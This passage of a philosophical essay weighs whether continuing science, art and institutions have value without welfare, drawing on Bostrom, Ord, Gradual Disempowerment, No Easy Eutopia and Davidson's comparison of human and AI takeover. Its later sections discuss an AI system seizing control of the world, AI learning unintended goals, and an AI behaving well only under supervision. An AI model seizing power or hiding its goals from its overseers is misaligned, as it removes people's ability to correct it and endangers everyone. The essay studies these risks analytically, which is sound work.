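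His remark is about as close as anyone has come to claiming that continuity is enough, even without people. It would apply to unconscious machines as well as conscious ones, since both would have learned from the same texts. Dan Faggella, the symposium's organizer, wants more than continuity. He thinks the capacity for experience may be the most precious thing in the universe, and hopes that AI could spread it further than we can. By that standard, Bostrom's society would be a disaster, even though Faggella doesn't mind whether humans survive.

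Samuel's phrase can mean that a thing has value only if it benefits someone, or only if someone is there to appreciate it. A mathematician who understands a beautiful proof but gets nothing out of it appreciates the proof without benefiting from it. The philosopher Nandi Theunissen defends a version of the first, stricter view, on which things are valuable because they benefit someone or stand to. This raises an obvious worry about what makes the beneficiaries valuable. She answers that people can be good for themselves, because they have aims that give their lives a point and can lead lives that are good for them. Nothing in Bostrom's society could be valuable in this way, however clever it was.

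None of these views counts against enhanced rulers in particular. The rulers are people, so whatever benefits them has value to someone, and a defender of the GenRich could agree with Samuel.

### A proof that nobody understands

Suppose the machines in Bostrom's society print a correct proof of a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and nobody is there to read it. The theorem was true before they proved it, and it would be true in every possible future, including one in which we die out tomorrow. Its truth alone therefore can't make one future better than another. The value of proving a theorem presumably lies in someone coming to know that it is true.

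In the passage Moore attacks in *Hedonism*, Sidgwick says that knowledge can exist only in minds, yet a person may care more about the development of knowledge than about whether any particular mind has it. Many scientists are like this. A physicist may not mind who finds the answer, but it would be odd not to mind whether anyone does.

Understanding comes in degrees. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Hardly anyone has worked through all of those cases by hand, but mathematicians know what the theorem means and why checking them proves it. If the machines' proof were so long that a reader could grasp only its first and last pages, that reader would still learn something from it, but with no readers it would be no different from any other marks on paper.

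Music is similar, except that it also calls for feeling. In *The Ideal*, Moore imagines someone who hears every note of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony but none of the melodic or harmonic relations between them. This listener misses even the smallest beautiful part. Moore also thinks that recognizing beautiful qualities isn't enough without an appropriate emotion. The fifth generation of the choir's enhanced families would lack that emotion, because they understood Bach's harmony perfectly but felt nothing at the grief in the *Passion*. A loudspeaker in an empty hall would lack both the understanding and the emotion.

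Bostrom's society may well have no continuity, which requires a chain of people who inherit, understand and develop what came before. The machines copy our files and improve on our designs, so in a sense they inherit and develop. They also understand, if understanding a theory means being able to use and extend it. But no one in this society is conscious, so the chain contains no people, at least in the sense that matters to most of us.

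If continuity needs minds, a defender of premise 1 can escape the objection, because a society without continuity can't show that continuity is worthless. But we should then ask why continuity needs minds. The most likely answers are that understanding is a good experience or a good thing for a person to have, and either would make the value of continuity depend at least partly on welfare.

A better test keeps the minds and removes only the welfare. Suppose an island is inhabited by mathematicians whose pleasures and pains exactly balance over their lives, and whose desires are satisfied about as often as they are frustrated. They inherit number theory, understand it and prove new theorems. The claim that this island is better than an empty one is much more plausible than the claim that Bostrom's society is better than a dead planet. But if knowledge is part of welfare, we would have to give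 the mathematicians more pain or frustration to bring their total welfare back to zero, and the island would then look less attractive. So the claim that continuity has value without welfare is plausible only when there are minds that understand what they have inherited, and even then that value is hard to separate from their welfare.

### When institutions no longer need people

Institutions could also stop benefiting people who are still alive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen as AI improves, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Economies, cultures and states now give people roughly what they want, partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true, and the paper claims that this dependence is a large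 part of why they remain useful to us.

People earn wages and spend them, so firms make what people want. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI does most of the work, wages fall and most people lose influence over what firms make. Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why firms would replace workers with AI. Firms that let AI make decisions faster would beat their competitors, and developers can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and meet safety rules for human workers. People stop learning skills they expect to lose value, which makes the switch to AI more likely.

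The result could be mild or severe. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays workers 60, and AI then raises output to 1,000. If workers' share falls to 10%, they receive 100 and are better off, though they direct far less of the economy. The paper calls this relative disempowerment. If their share falls to 3%, they receive 30, half of what they had, while AI firms bid up the price of land and energy. Workers could then struggle to afford necessities in an economy ten times as large, which is absolute disempowerment.

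Culture has depended on people to make songs, customs and beliefs and pass them on. A belief that ruins everyone who holds it usually ends up with too few believers to spread it. AI systems can now write, compose and offer companionship. As they produce and select more of what people see, and perhaps trade ideas with each other, a way of life could spread without benefiting the people who follow it. For example, there might be more new music than ever, chosen because it kept people listening longer or because it suited AI systems.

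Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and people can refuse to fill any of these roles. A government that gets most of its money from taxes on AI profits has much less reason to care whether its citizens are represented. Rulers in some oil states already need less from the public because they can sell oil. AI could also give governments far more influence over what people believe, making it harder for citizens to organize.

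Problems in one system would make the others worse. Citizens might vote for higher taxes on AI firms to protect their incomes, but those firms could use their wealth to influence the vote and the newspapers, and so win favourable laws that make them richer still. Kulveit and colleagues add that even cruel regimes in the past depended on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A regime run largely by machines might survive without meeting them.

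The main objection is that people who own reliably obedient AI systems can use them to defend their interests. An AI adviser could warn voters that they were losing influence, and the voters could demand a share in AI companies before it was too late. The paper answers that aligning each system with its designers' intentions isn't enough, because anyone who keeps humans in charge will lose out to competitors who don't. That answer is convincing for a single firm, but less so for a government that can set the same rules for every firm. Several large countries acting together could do more.

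Pensions also give us reason to doubt that people need to be useful to be looked after. Rich countries spend a lot on pensioners, most of whom have stopped working, because pensioners vote and because their children pay taxes and expect to be old themselves one day. So votes and family ties can replace economic usefulness for a large group, but we don't know whether they would be enough if almost nobody worked, because nobody has seen a society like that.

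Kulveit and colleagues say that even relative disempowerment, with no fall in living standards, would be an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer direct resources to the ends they chose. Their concern goes beyond comfort, but they aren't claiming that continuity has value. In their scenario, markets and ministries continue, but people lose the power to decide what those institutions are for.

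### An economy run by enhanced humans

Much of this mechanism applies to Naturals under the GenRich. If enhanced workers produce 99% of a country's output and pay 99% of its taxes, a general strike by everyone else reduces output and tax revenue by at most 1%, so the government has little financial reason to listen to them. In Silver's story Naturals still do service and manual work, so they could cause real trouble by stopping, but they would lose that advantage if machines took over those jobs. Since the GenRich have no use for a well-educated Natural, this theory would lead us to expect schools like those of 2350, which keep their form without their old purpose.

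But being useful never guaranteed decent treatment. The owners of the Laurion mines needed their slaves and treated them appallingly. They had a reason to keep enough miners alive to dig, but not to free them. People gain more from being needed when they can refuse to work, as free workers can. So if the GenRich stopped needing Naturals, free Naturals would lose their bargaining power, and the owners of enslaved Naturals could lose even their reason to feed them.

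Other parts of the argument don't carry over. Enhanced humans are people whose lives can go well or badly, so an economy that served only them would still benefit someone. We can't judge whether it would be a good economy from Bostrom's society, where no one benefits. It would also keep producing many of the things unenhanced people need, because the GenRich eat, fall ill and live in houses, and would want farms and hospitals. The AI economy in *Gradual Disempowerment*, by contrast, might devote nearly everything to computing for purposes no human cares about. Still, the goods made for the GenRich would help Naturals only if they could pay for them or if somebody chose to share.

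Enhanced workers would also displace other people more slowly than AI workers would, because they can't be copied. Suppose a GenRich lawyer earns $1,000 an hour and could do her accounts in one hour, while a Natural bookkeeper takes two. She would pay him $30 an hour, since the $60 total is less than she earns in the hour she saves. But if a firm could run a copy of her for $5 an hour, the copy would do the accounts for $5, and the bookkeeper could charge no more than $2.50 an hour to compete. If a tenth of the population were enhanced, there would still be plenty of work that the GenRich were too busy to do, though it might be dull and give Naturals no say in how anything was run.

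On the other hand, *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a loss of control that nobody need intend, while an enhanced class could deliberately agree on a plan and restrict the vote while the economy still depended on everyone else. Slow displacement would give Naturals time to prepare for such a takeover. While they still did 40% of the work, a strike might win them shares in the large companies and a veto over constitutional changes, which would remain valuable after the GenRich stopped needing their labour.

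## A lasting human regime that falls short of a good future

Naturals who won a veto while the GenRich still needed their labour might keep it. If they missed that chance, a small group of enhanced people, or of ordinary people with obedient AI systems, might rule for as long as humanity lasts, while scientists went on publishing and orchestras went on playing. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, philosophers who helped make human extinction a subject of serious research, would put this future in the same category as extinction, although humanity would survive.

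### Catastrophe without extinction

In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Højme (2019), in *Whose Survival?*, quotes this definition along with Bostrom's four kinds of disaster. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but can never become posthuman. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arrives, but it achieves only a very narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilization gradually loses the things we value, as in the economy without consciousness.

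Permanent rule by cruel enhanced humans would be a shriek. If the rulers were unenhanced, relied on AI and banned enhancement for everyone, their rule would be a crunch. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) calls both an "unrecoverable dystopia", a world "with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form".

Both philosophers measure the loss by what humanity could otherwise have become. Ord points out that our species is about two hundred thousand years old and that the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years more. That is enough time for millions of generations and for ending disease, poverty and injustice. If the best future is worth 100 points, the regime 5 and extinction 0, then the regime loses 95 points and extinction would lose only 5 more.

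Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of thumb is to maximize the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The regime and extinction both count as existential catastrophes, so the rule can't be used to decide which is better. Suppose the best future is worth 100, extinction 0 and the regime 5. A policy with a 50% chance of the best future and a 50% chance of extinction is worth 50, and a policy that replaces extinction with the regime is worth 52.5, but maxipok ranks them equally. It would still rank them equally if the regime were worth −200, which would make the second policy worth −50.

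Measuring by potential can also overlook victims. Højme objects that Bostrom's concern for humanity in general leaves out the lives people actually live. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that genocide fits Bostrom's definition, because its perpetrators want to remake the human condition permanently, and asks why he never built this into his philosophy. If enhanced rulers killed every unenhanced person, repented after a century and went on to a future worth 95, humanity would have lost very little of its potential.

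Ord gives another reason for protecting humanity, based on our ties to the past. The second chapter of *The Precipice* opens with a passage by the philosopher Annette Baier, who asks us to see ourselves as heirs of families, nations, cultures and traditions. Ord also cites Edmund Burke's description of society as a partnership between the living, the dead and people not yet born. We can't give the dead anything in return for language or medicine, but we can pass these on and improve them. A generation that let humanity die out would break the partnership.

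The regime seems better than extinction in one way, since somebody would still inherit what earlier people made. But most of those people weren't thinking of enhanced descendants when they built schools and drained marshes, and the regime keeps much of the inheritance from most of the heirs. Ord also says that an unrecoverable dystopia would have "little or no value" even though its civilization is intact. This is hard to reconcile with an additive reading, on which intact institutions add a great deal of value apart from welfare.

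### Why most surviving futures might fall far short

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that most futures in which humanity survives are likely to fall far below the best, even if no tyrant ever takes power. If they are right, a value as low as 5 could be reasonable even for a world with excellent science and some very happy people. The essay comes from Forethought, a research organization that studies how to prepare for advanced AI.

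They measure a future's value by comparing it with a gamble. A future is worth 5 out of 100 if having it for certain is as good as a 5% chance of the best future and a 95% chance of extinction. The "best" future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future is "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as that, and a "eutopia" if it is at least 90% as good.

Moorhouse and MacAskill first argue from history. Since farming began, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjection of women, cruel punishments or rigid ranks, and often not even the victims could see that these were wrong. They think we are living through a moral catastrophe too, citing the tens of billions of animals that suffer on farms every year. An opponent of abortion would point instead to more than 70 million abortions a year, and a socialist to extreme inequality, but all of them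 would agree that one great wrong can remove much of a world's value even if most other things go well.

Wealth and freedom might not be enough to prevent this. The essay describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people at any one time, who live in peace, choose among many cultures and have restored the natural world. They could still be unknowingly making a terrible mistake. They might own conscious digital minds, or design their children to be content with mediocre lives. If they chose bliss without knowledge or friendship, they would lose nearly everything that matters on an objective list theory of welfare. A hedonist would say they had wasted most of their resources if they pursued knowledge and achievement at the expense of pleasure.

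Some of the possible mistakes resemble rule by enhanced humans. People with short, natural lives might live beside others with extraordinarily long and wonderful ones. Or the first generation able to make its values permanent might do so before thinking hard about them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be more like a product of several factors than a sum. Suppose there are five factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average future then has about 3% of the maximum value, and three quarters of futures have less than 3.4%. A future better than 99.9% of the others has only about 48%.

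The regime might score 0.9 on each of science, art, wealth and peace, but only 0.08 on how it treats people. The average of these scores is 0.74, but their product is 0.9⁴ × 0.08 ≈ 0.05.

In this model, the value of continuity depends on the other factors. Raising the regime's score for science from 0.45 to 0.9 would add about 2.6 points. The same improvement would add about 26 points in a society that scored 0.8 on how it treats people, and nothing in one that scored 0. So the model is closer to the conditional reading than to the additive one, although the value of continuity falls gradually as treatment gets worse. But since no factor can be negative, the model can't represent a regime worse than extinction. Moorhouse says in *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that they don't think such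 futures are very unlikely or worth ignoring.

Their second argument is about how value grows with resources. On a "linear" view, such as classical utilitarianism, twice the resources can produce twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within our reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Most ways of using those galaxies would probably also produce far less value than the best way. So on a linear view, hardly any future is mostly great.

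Someone could instead set an upper limit on how much value is possible. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which is vast and may contain many other civilizations, humanity's contribution is so small that the view is linear in practice. If it applies only to the difference humanity makes, the view's implications depend heavily on how we combine good and bad things.

For example, suppose an amount x of good things is worth 100x ÷ (1 + x), which approaches 100 but never reaches it, and an amount x of bad things subtracts value by the same formula. A regime with a huge, contented ruling class and a small class of wretched subjects might contain 1,000 units of good and 10 of bad. If we value the good and the bad separately and then subtract, the regime scores 99.9 − 90.9 = 9. If we subtract the units first, 990 units of good remain, and the regime scores 99.9.

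The second method would make it easy to reach a nearly ideal future, but only because it lets the rulers' happiness offset the subjects' misery. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the first is more natural, although it implies that a civilization spread across all those galaxies would fail to be mostly great if even one part in 10²² of it were bad. They object to the second method because, if a million galaxies of misery exactly balanced a million galaxies of happiness, adding one happy solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

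### Objections to *No Easy Eutopia*

The conclusion is hard to accept when applied to a concrete choice. Suppose we could choose between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 10% chance of the very best future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their intuitions strongly favour the utopia, though they think those intuitions are mistaken. Someone who trusts the intuition more than the theory can reasonably reject the linear view instead.

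A low score also doesn't show that a future is bad. Moorhouse himself warns that if our world lost all its pain and injustice, it might still achieve only a tiny fraction of the best future's value, but its joy and discovery would be real. On a linear view, the common-sense utopia might score far less than 5 because it is small, while a tyranny spread across many galaxies, with slightly more happiness than misery, could score more. The score alone therefore doesn't distinguish a modest, decent future from a vast, cruel one, and a critic of enhanced rule needs to look at how people live as well as how much potential they have lost.

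Carl Shulman raised a different problem in a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum. If a future's value depends on getting very many things right, then after any improvement we make, people will still get most of them wrong. Raising the future's value from a ten-billionth of the best possible to a billionth is a tenfold gain, but the result is still tiny. Shulman thinks we should care more about worlds where people would reliably get things right unless something stopped them, such as "a nasty whimsical permanent dictatorship". MacAskill replied that if value depended on five factors instead of a hundred, fixing one could matter a great deal.

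On Shulman's view, the regime may be even worse than it looks from its score, because the alternative could have been close to 100. If the fragile view is right, people would probably have ended up at about 3 even without a tyrant, so the regime would make the future only a little worse than it was likely to be.

Another reader, Rafael, preferred to compare society to a ship that should reach better parts of the sea, rather than to an expedition to one small island it will probably miss. Moorhouse hoped both views would recommend much the same things, and said concentrated power looks bad on either. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill thinks the main weakness of the whole better-futures approach is that nobody knows how easy it is to improve futures in which humanity survives.

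Moorhouse also describes a disagreement close to the question of continuity. People with a "humanity forever" view think a great future has to be recognizably human in its values, and one run by AI successors might seem empty to them even if nothing in it was morally offensive. Others think a great future would have to be radically different from the present, which is roughly Dan Faggella's position. Someone with a "humanity forever" view would presumably give the regime more than 5, but only if they didn't count cruelty as a failure to carry on human values.

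### Whether a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) compares an AI system that seizes control of the world with a person or small group that uses AI to do so. He leans towards thinking that the human takeover would be worse. People who want human rulers to control advanced AI often assume instead that even bad human rule would be better than rule by machines. Forethought published the piece as a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the conclusions.

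Davidson starts with typical cases. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still gain from them. AI developers can repeatedly reward kindness and honesty, and they can watch a system far more closely than a society can watch its citizens. So he expects the average AI system to meet human moral standards better than the average person. He accepts that this may change, because future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks such as programming, which reward success rather than decency.

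But neither kind of ruler would be typical, since most people and, he hopes, most AI systems would never seize power. AI usurpers could have worse values than human usurpers even if AI systems have better values on average. Suppose we score how good their values are, and humans average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, while AI systems average 60 with a standard deviation of 30 because we know much less about what their values will be. If only those scoring below 40 seize power, human usurpers average about 35 and AI usurpers about 22.

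Davidson then questions this framing, arguing that whether someone seizes power depends less on how good their goals are than on whether they respect laws, property and other people's freedom. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the system cooperative, but they might still have given it fairly good goals. He also doubts that its goals would be alien, because he thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both humans and AI systems learn.

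A human takeover also selects for bad character. Davidson expects the person who seizes power to be self-obsessed and to have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, ruthless manipulation and psychopathy. People can also be sadistic or vengeful. An AI system with alien values might use the whole universe for something worthless, but it would have no reason to torture anyone for revenge. On the other hand, many people behave badly because they gain from it, and an unchallenged ruler with unlimited wealth would have less to gain. The discussion of genetically enhanced children also raised the fear of a cruel owner of an obedient AI, but Davidson adds a reason to expect cruelty from people who seize power.

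| Davidson's point | Takeover it counts against | What it concerns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers reward kindness, while evolution often rewarded selfishness | Human | Character |
| People who seize power are probably ruthless | Human | Character |
| People may be sadistic or vengeful | Human | Character |
| An AI system that seizes power has escaped its training in cooperation | AI | Character |
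| Its values may be alien | AI | Continuity and character |
| Training on automated tasks may give it drives of little human value | AI | Continuity and character |
| Humans are more likely to mishandle threats and other dangers | Human | Competence |

Only the points about alien values and automated tasks have much to do with continuity, and Davidson gives neither enough weight to change his conclusion. He plays down the point about alien values by arguing that human values change too. A thousand years ago people might have said that only God was good, and human values may change as much again while humans stay in control. If he is right that AI systems will have goals we recognize, an AI ruler might also care about science and art. So anyone who prefers the human regime because of continuity has to predict that human usurpers would care more about science and art than AI usurpers would,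 though a narcissist with obedient machines might not care about either.

### Replies to Davidson

Commenters on the LessWrong post *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disagreed with it mainly about extinction and about whether people could recover from bad rule.

Several thought he was too optimistic about AI training. One pointed out that AI systems often learn goals different from those their trainers intended. A system meant to recognize tumours learned to recognize rulers instead, because the photographs of tumours had rulers in them. Another raised the familiar worry that an AI system's good behaviour under supervision is little evidence of its goals. If that is right, nearly any AI system that could take over would have almost random goals, and most such goals would lead to human extinction.

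One commenter argued that hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out. A defender of Davidson replied that no one has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler needed other people's cooperation, but a dictator who could replace people with machines might kill more than 95% of humanity, which the defender thought wouldn't be much different ethically from extinction. The first commenter called the two outcomes "extremely different", because things may get better as long as some people are alive.

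They also disagreed about whether a dictator would want human company. One thought that once people are fed and safe, most of what they want involves other people, such as their love or fear, and that machines would be a poor substitute. The other expected AI companions to be funnier, braver and more attractive than human ones. Even if the first is right, a dictator who wants everyone to cower will keep people alive to frighten them, which would be bad for their welfare.

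Someone else suggested that a dictator's cruelty would have a limited reach. Few people have strong wishes about distant galaxies, so life might be terrible near the palace and quite good a few thousand light years away. One reply was that a power-hungry ruler would instead send machines to collect all the matter they could reach and store its energy for the ruler's own use.

One commenter observed that human and AI takeover may not be very distinct, because any human who conquered the world would see, decide and act largely through AI. This is a particular problem for the argument from continuity, because a ruler whose brain merges with machines over several centuries may be human by descent but share less with us than an AI system trained on our books.

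### When a surviving civilization is worse than none

The regime has a value of 5 only if the good in it outweighs the bad. Suppose it contains 15 units of good, 4 of them from continuing science and art, and 10 units of suffering. Someone who thinks suffering matters twice as much as good things would value it at 15 − 20 = −5 and so consider extinction better. The 4 units from continuity change whether the regime is better than extinction only for people who weight suffering between 1.1 and 1.5 times as heavily as good things.

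Other suffering-focused views don't use a weight, because they deny that any amount of good can make up for extreme suffering. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan asks his brother whether he would agree to make everyone happy in the end if it required torturing one small child. Someone who agrees with Ivan that the answer is no will not change their mind if the rulers' science is worth 4,000 units instead of 4.

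The risk of a very bad future also matters. On one view that Moorhouse and MacAskill use as an example, the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best one is good. A chance of about one in 10,000 of the worst future would then cancel out a near-certainty of the best. If the most we could hope for were the regime, which has 5% of the best future's value, a one in 200,000 chance of the worst future would cancel it out.

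The main support for these views comes from what rival views imply. If enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, then a world with any number of tortured people can be better than one where everyone is blissful, as long as the first world also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. The regime could create such a world if its subjects were in torment and it had an enormous number of minor officials whose lives were barely worth living.

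However, a view that forbids all trade-offs with extreme suffering also counts against good societies. A kind, free civilization that lasted millions of years would certainly include some people who died in agony after accidents, and Ivan's principle implies that such a civilization should never have existed. Most people will find this too strong. Giving extreme suffering a heavy but finite weight is easier to defend, and can still imply that the regime is worse than extinction without implying the same about every future.

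Human extinction would also leave many animals suffering in the wild, with nobody to help them. A decent civilization might one day help, although rulers who ignore their own subjects probably wouldn't. Thinking an outcome would be better doesn't give anyone permission to bring it about. Someone who gives suffering great weight may be wrong, and has to live among people who disagree, so they have good reason to work on making the future less cruel instead of trying to bring about human extinction.

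### Traditions of criticism

A defender of the regime can answer that people may eventually reform it if humanity survives, and that living traditions make reform more likely. In 1772 James Somerset, an enslaved man whose owner was holding him on a ship bound for Jamaica, won his freedom in London through habeas corpus, a procedure already centuries old. In 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, condemned American slavery by the standards of the Declaration of Independence, whose main author owned slaves. Both men used traditions that had coexisted with slavery for generations. If enhanced rulers kept the law books and the old speeches, they would also keep arguments that people could use against their rule.

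This defence of continuity is instrumental, but continuity's instrumental value could be much greater than the final value of a few quartets. Suppose each generation has a 1% chance of replacing the regime with a future worth 80. After 100 generations, there is a 63% chance that one of them has succeeded. If we ignore the value lost while waiting, since humanity may have millions of generations ahead, the regime is worth about 53 instead of 5.

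Lock-in could remove most of this value without making reform impossible. Suppose the first generation has a 10% chance of reform, and the chance halves in each later generation because the rulers get better at staying in power. The chance that reform ever succeeds is then only about 19%, and the regime is worth about 19. If reform is impossible from the start, the regime is worth 5, even if many people still read Douglass.

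Davidson's commenters disagreed about which of these cases is more likely. One thought that almost any human takeover would be easier to recover from than most AI takeovers, because human rulers die, change their minds and care about other people. The aftermath of Stalin's death in March 1953 gives some support to this, since his successors were releasing prisoners from the camps within weeks. Davidson asked why a human ruler wouldn't get advice from a superintelligent AI on how to make their power permanent. The commenter agreed that a ruler would, and that the advice might include how to become immortal, but still thought a human would be easier to kill or persuade than an AI.

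Enhanced rulers without a loyal superintelligence would still need soldiers and officials, a dependence that Kulveit and colleagues fear AI could end. They would also still have children who read books that challenge their rulers' ideas, though immortality would remove the need for heirs. The defence is therefore much more convincing for rule by an enhanced class than for rule by one person with a loyal superintelligence.

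Traditions also have to be able to change something. The rulers might let scholars discuss *On Liberty* in seminars for ten thousand years because they knew nothing would come of it. The scholars would inherit, understand and develop a tradition of criticism. That tradition may have some final value, as number theory does, and it would matter to subjects who wanted to understand what was happening to them, but it would no longer help to correct anything.

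Rulers could find as much in the libraries to justify their power as their subjects could find to condemn it, because human traditions include more than criticism. One commenter's list of human motives for hurting people included revenge, religious dogma, the reinforcement of hierarchy and "preservation of traditions".

Even open debate might not lead people to better values. MacAskill and Moorhouse find it less plausible than it sounds that humans who reflected under good conditions would come to agree while AI systems would not. If the best future is a very narrow target, they think, shared human preferences are too weak to guide everyone to it. Something else would have to do so, such as the strength of the arguments, and that might persuade AI systems as well. In that case, continuity helps because it preserves arguments and lets people act on them. A human regime has an advantage over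 an AI regime here only if it is more willing to listen to those arguments.

If lock-in is complete, criticism can't reform the regime, and this defence fails. But people living under the regime could rarely be sure that lock-in was complete. Many Soviet citizens in 1980 expected the system to outlive them, and it ended in 1991. So the possibility of reform can be a reason to prefer a human regime to extinction even if the regime looks permanent, provided that the harm people suffer while waiting doesn't outweigh the good that reform would bring. If the chance of reform were 1% in each generation, it would take 69 generations, or roughly 1,700 years, for reform to become more likely than not, and many generations could live and die under the regime before it came.
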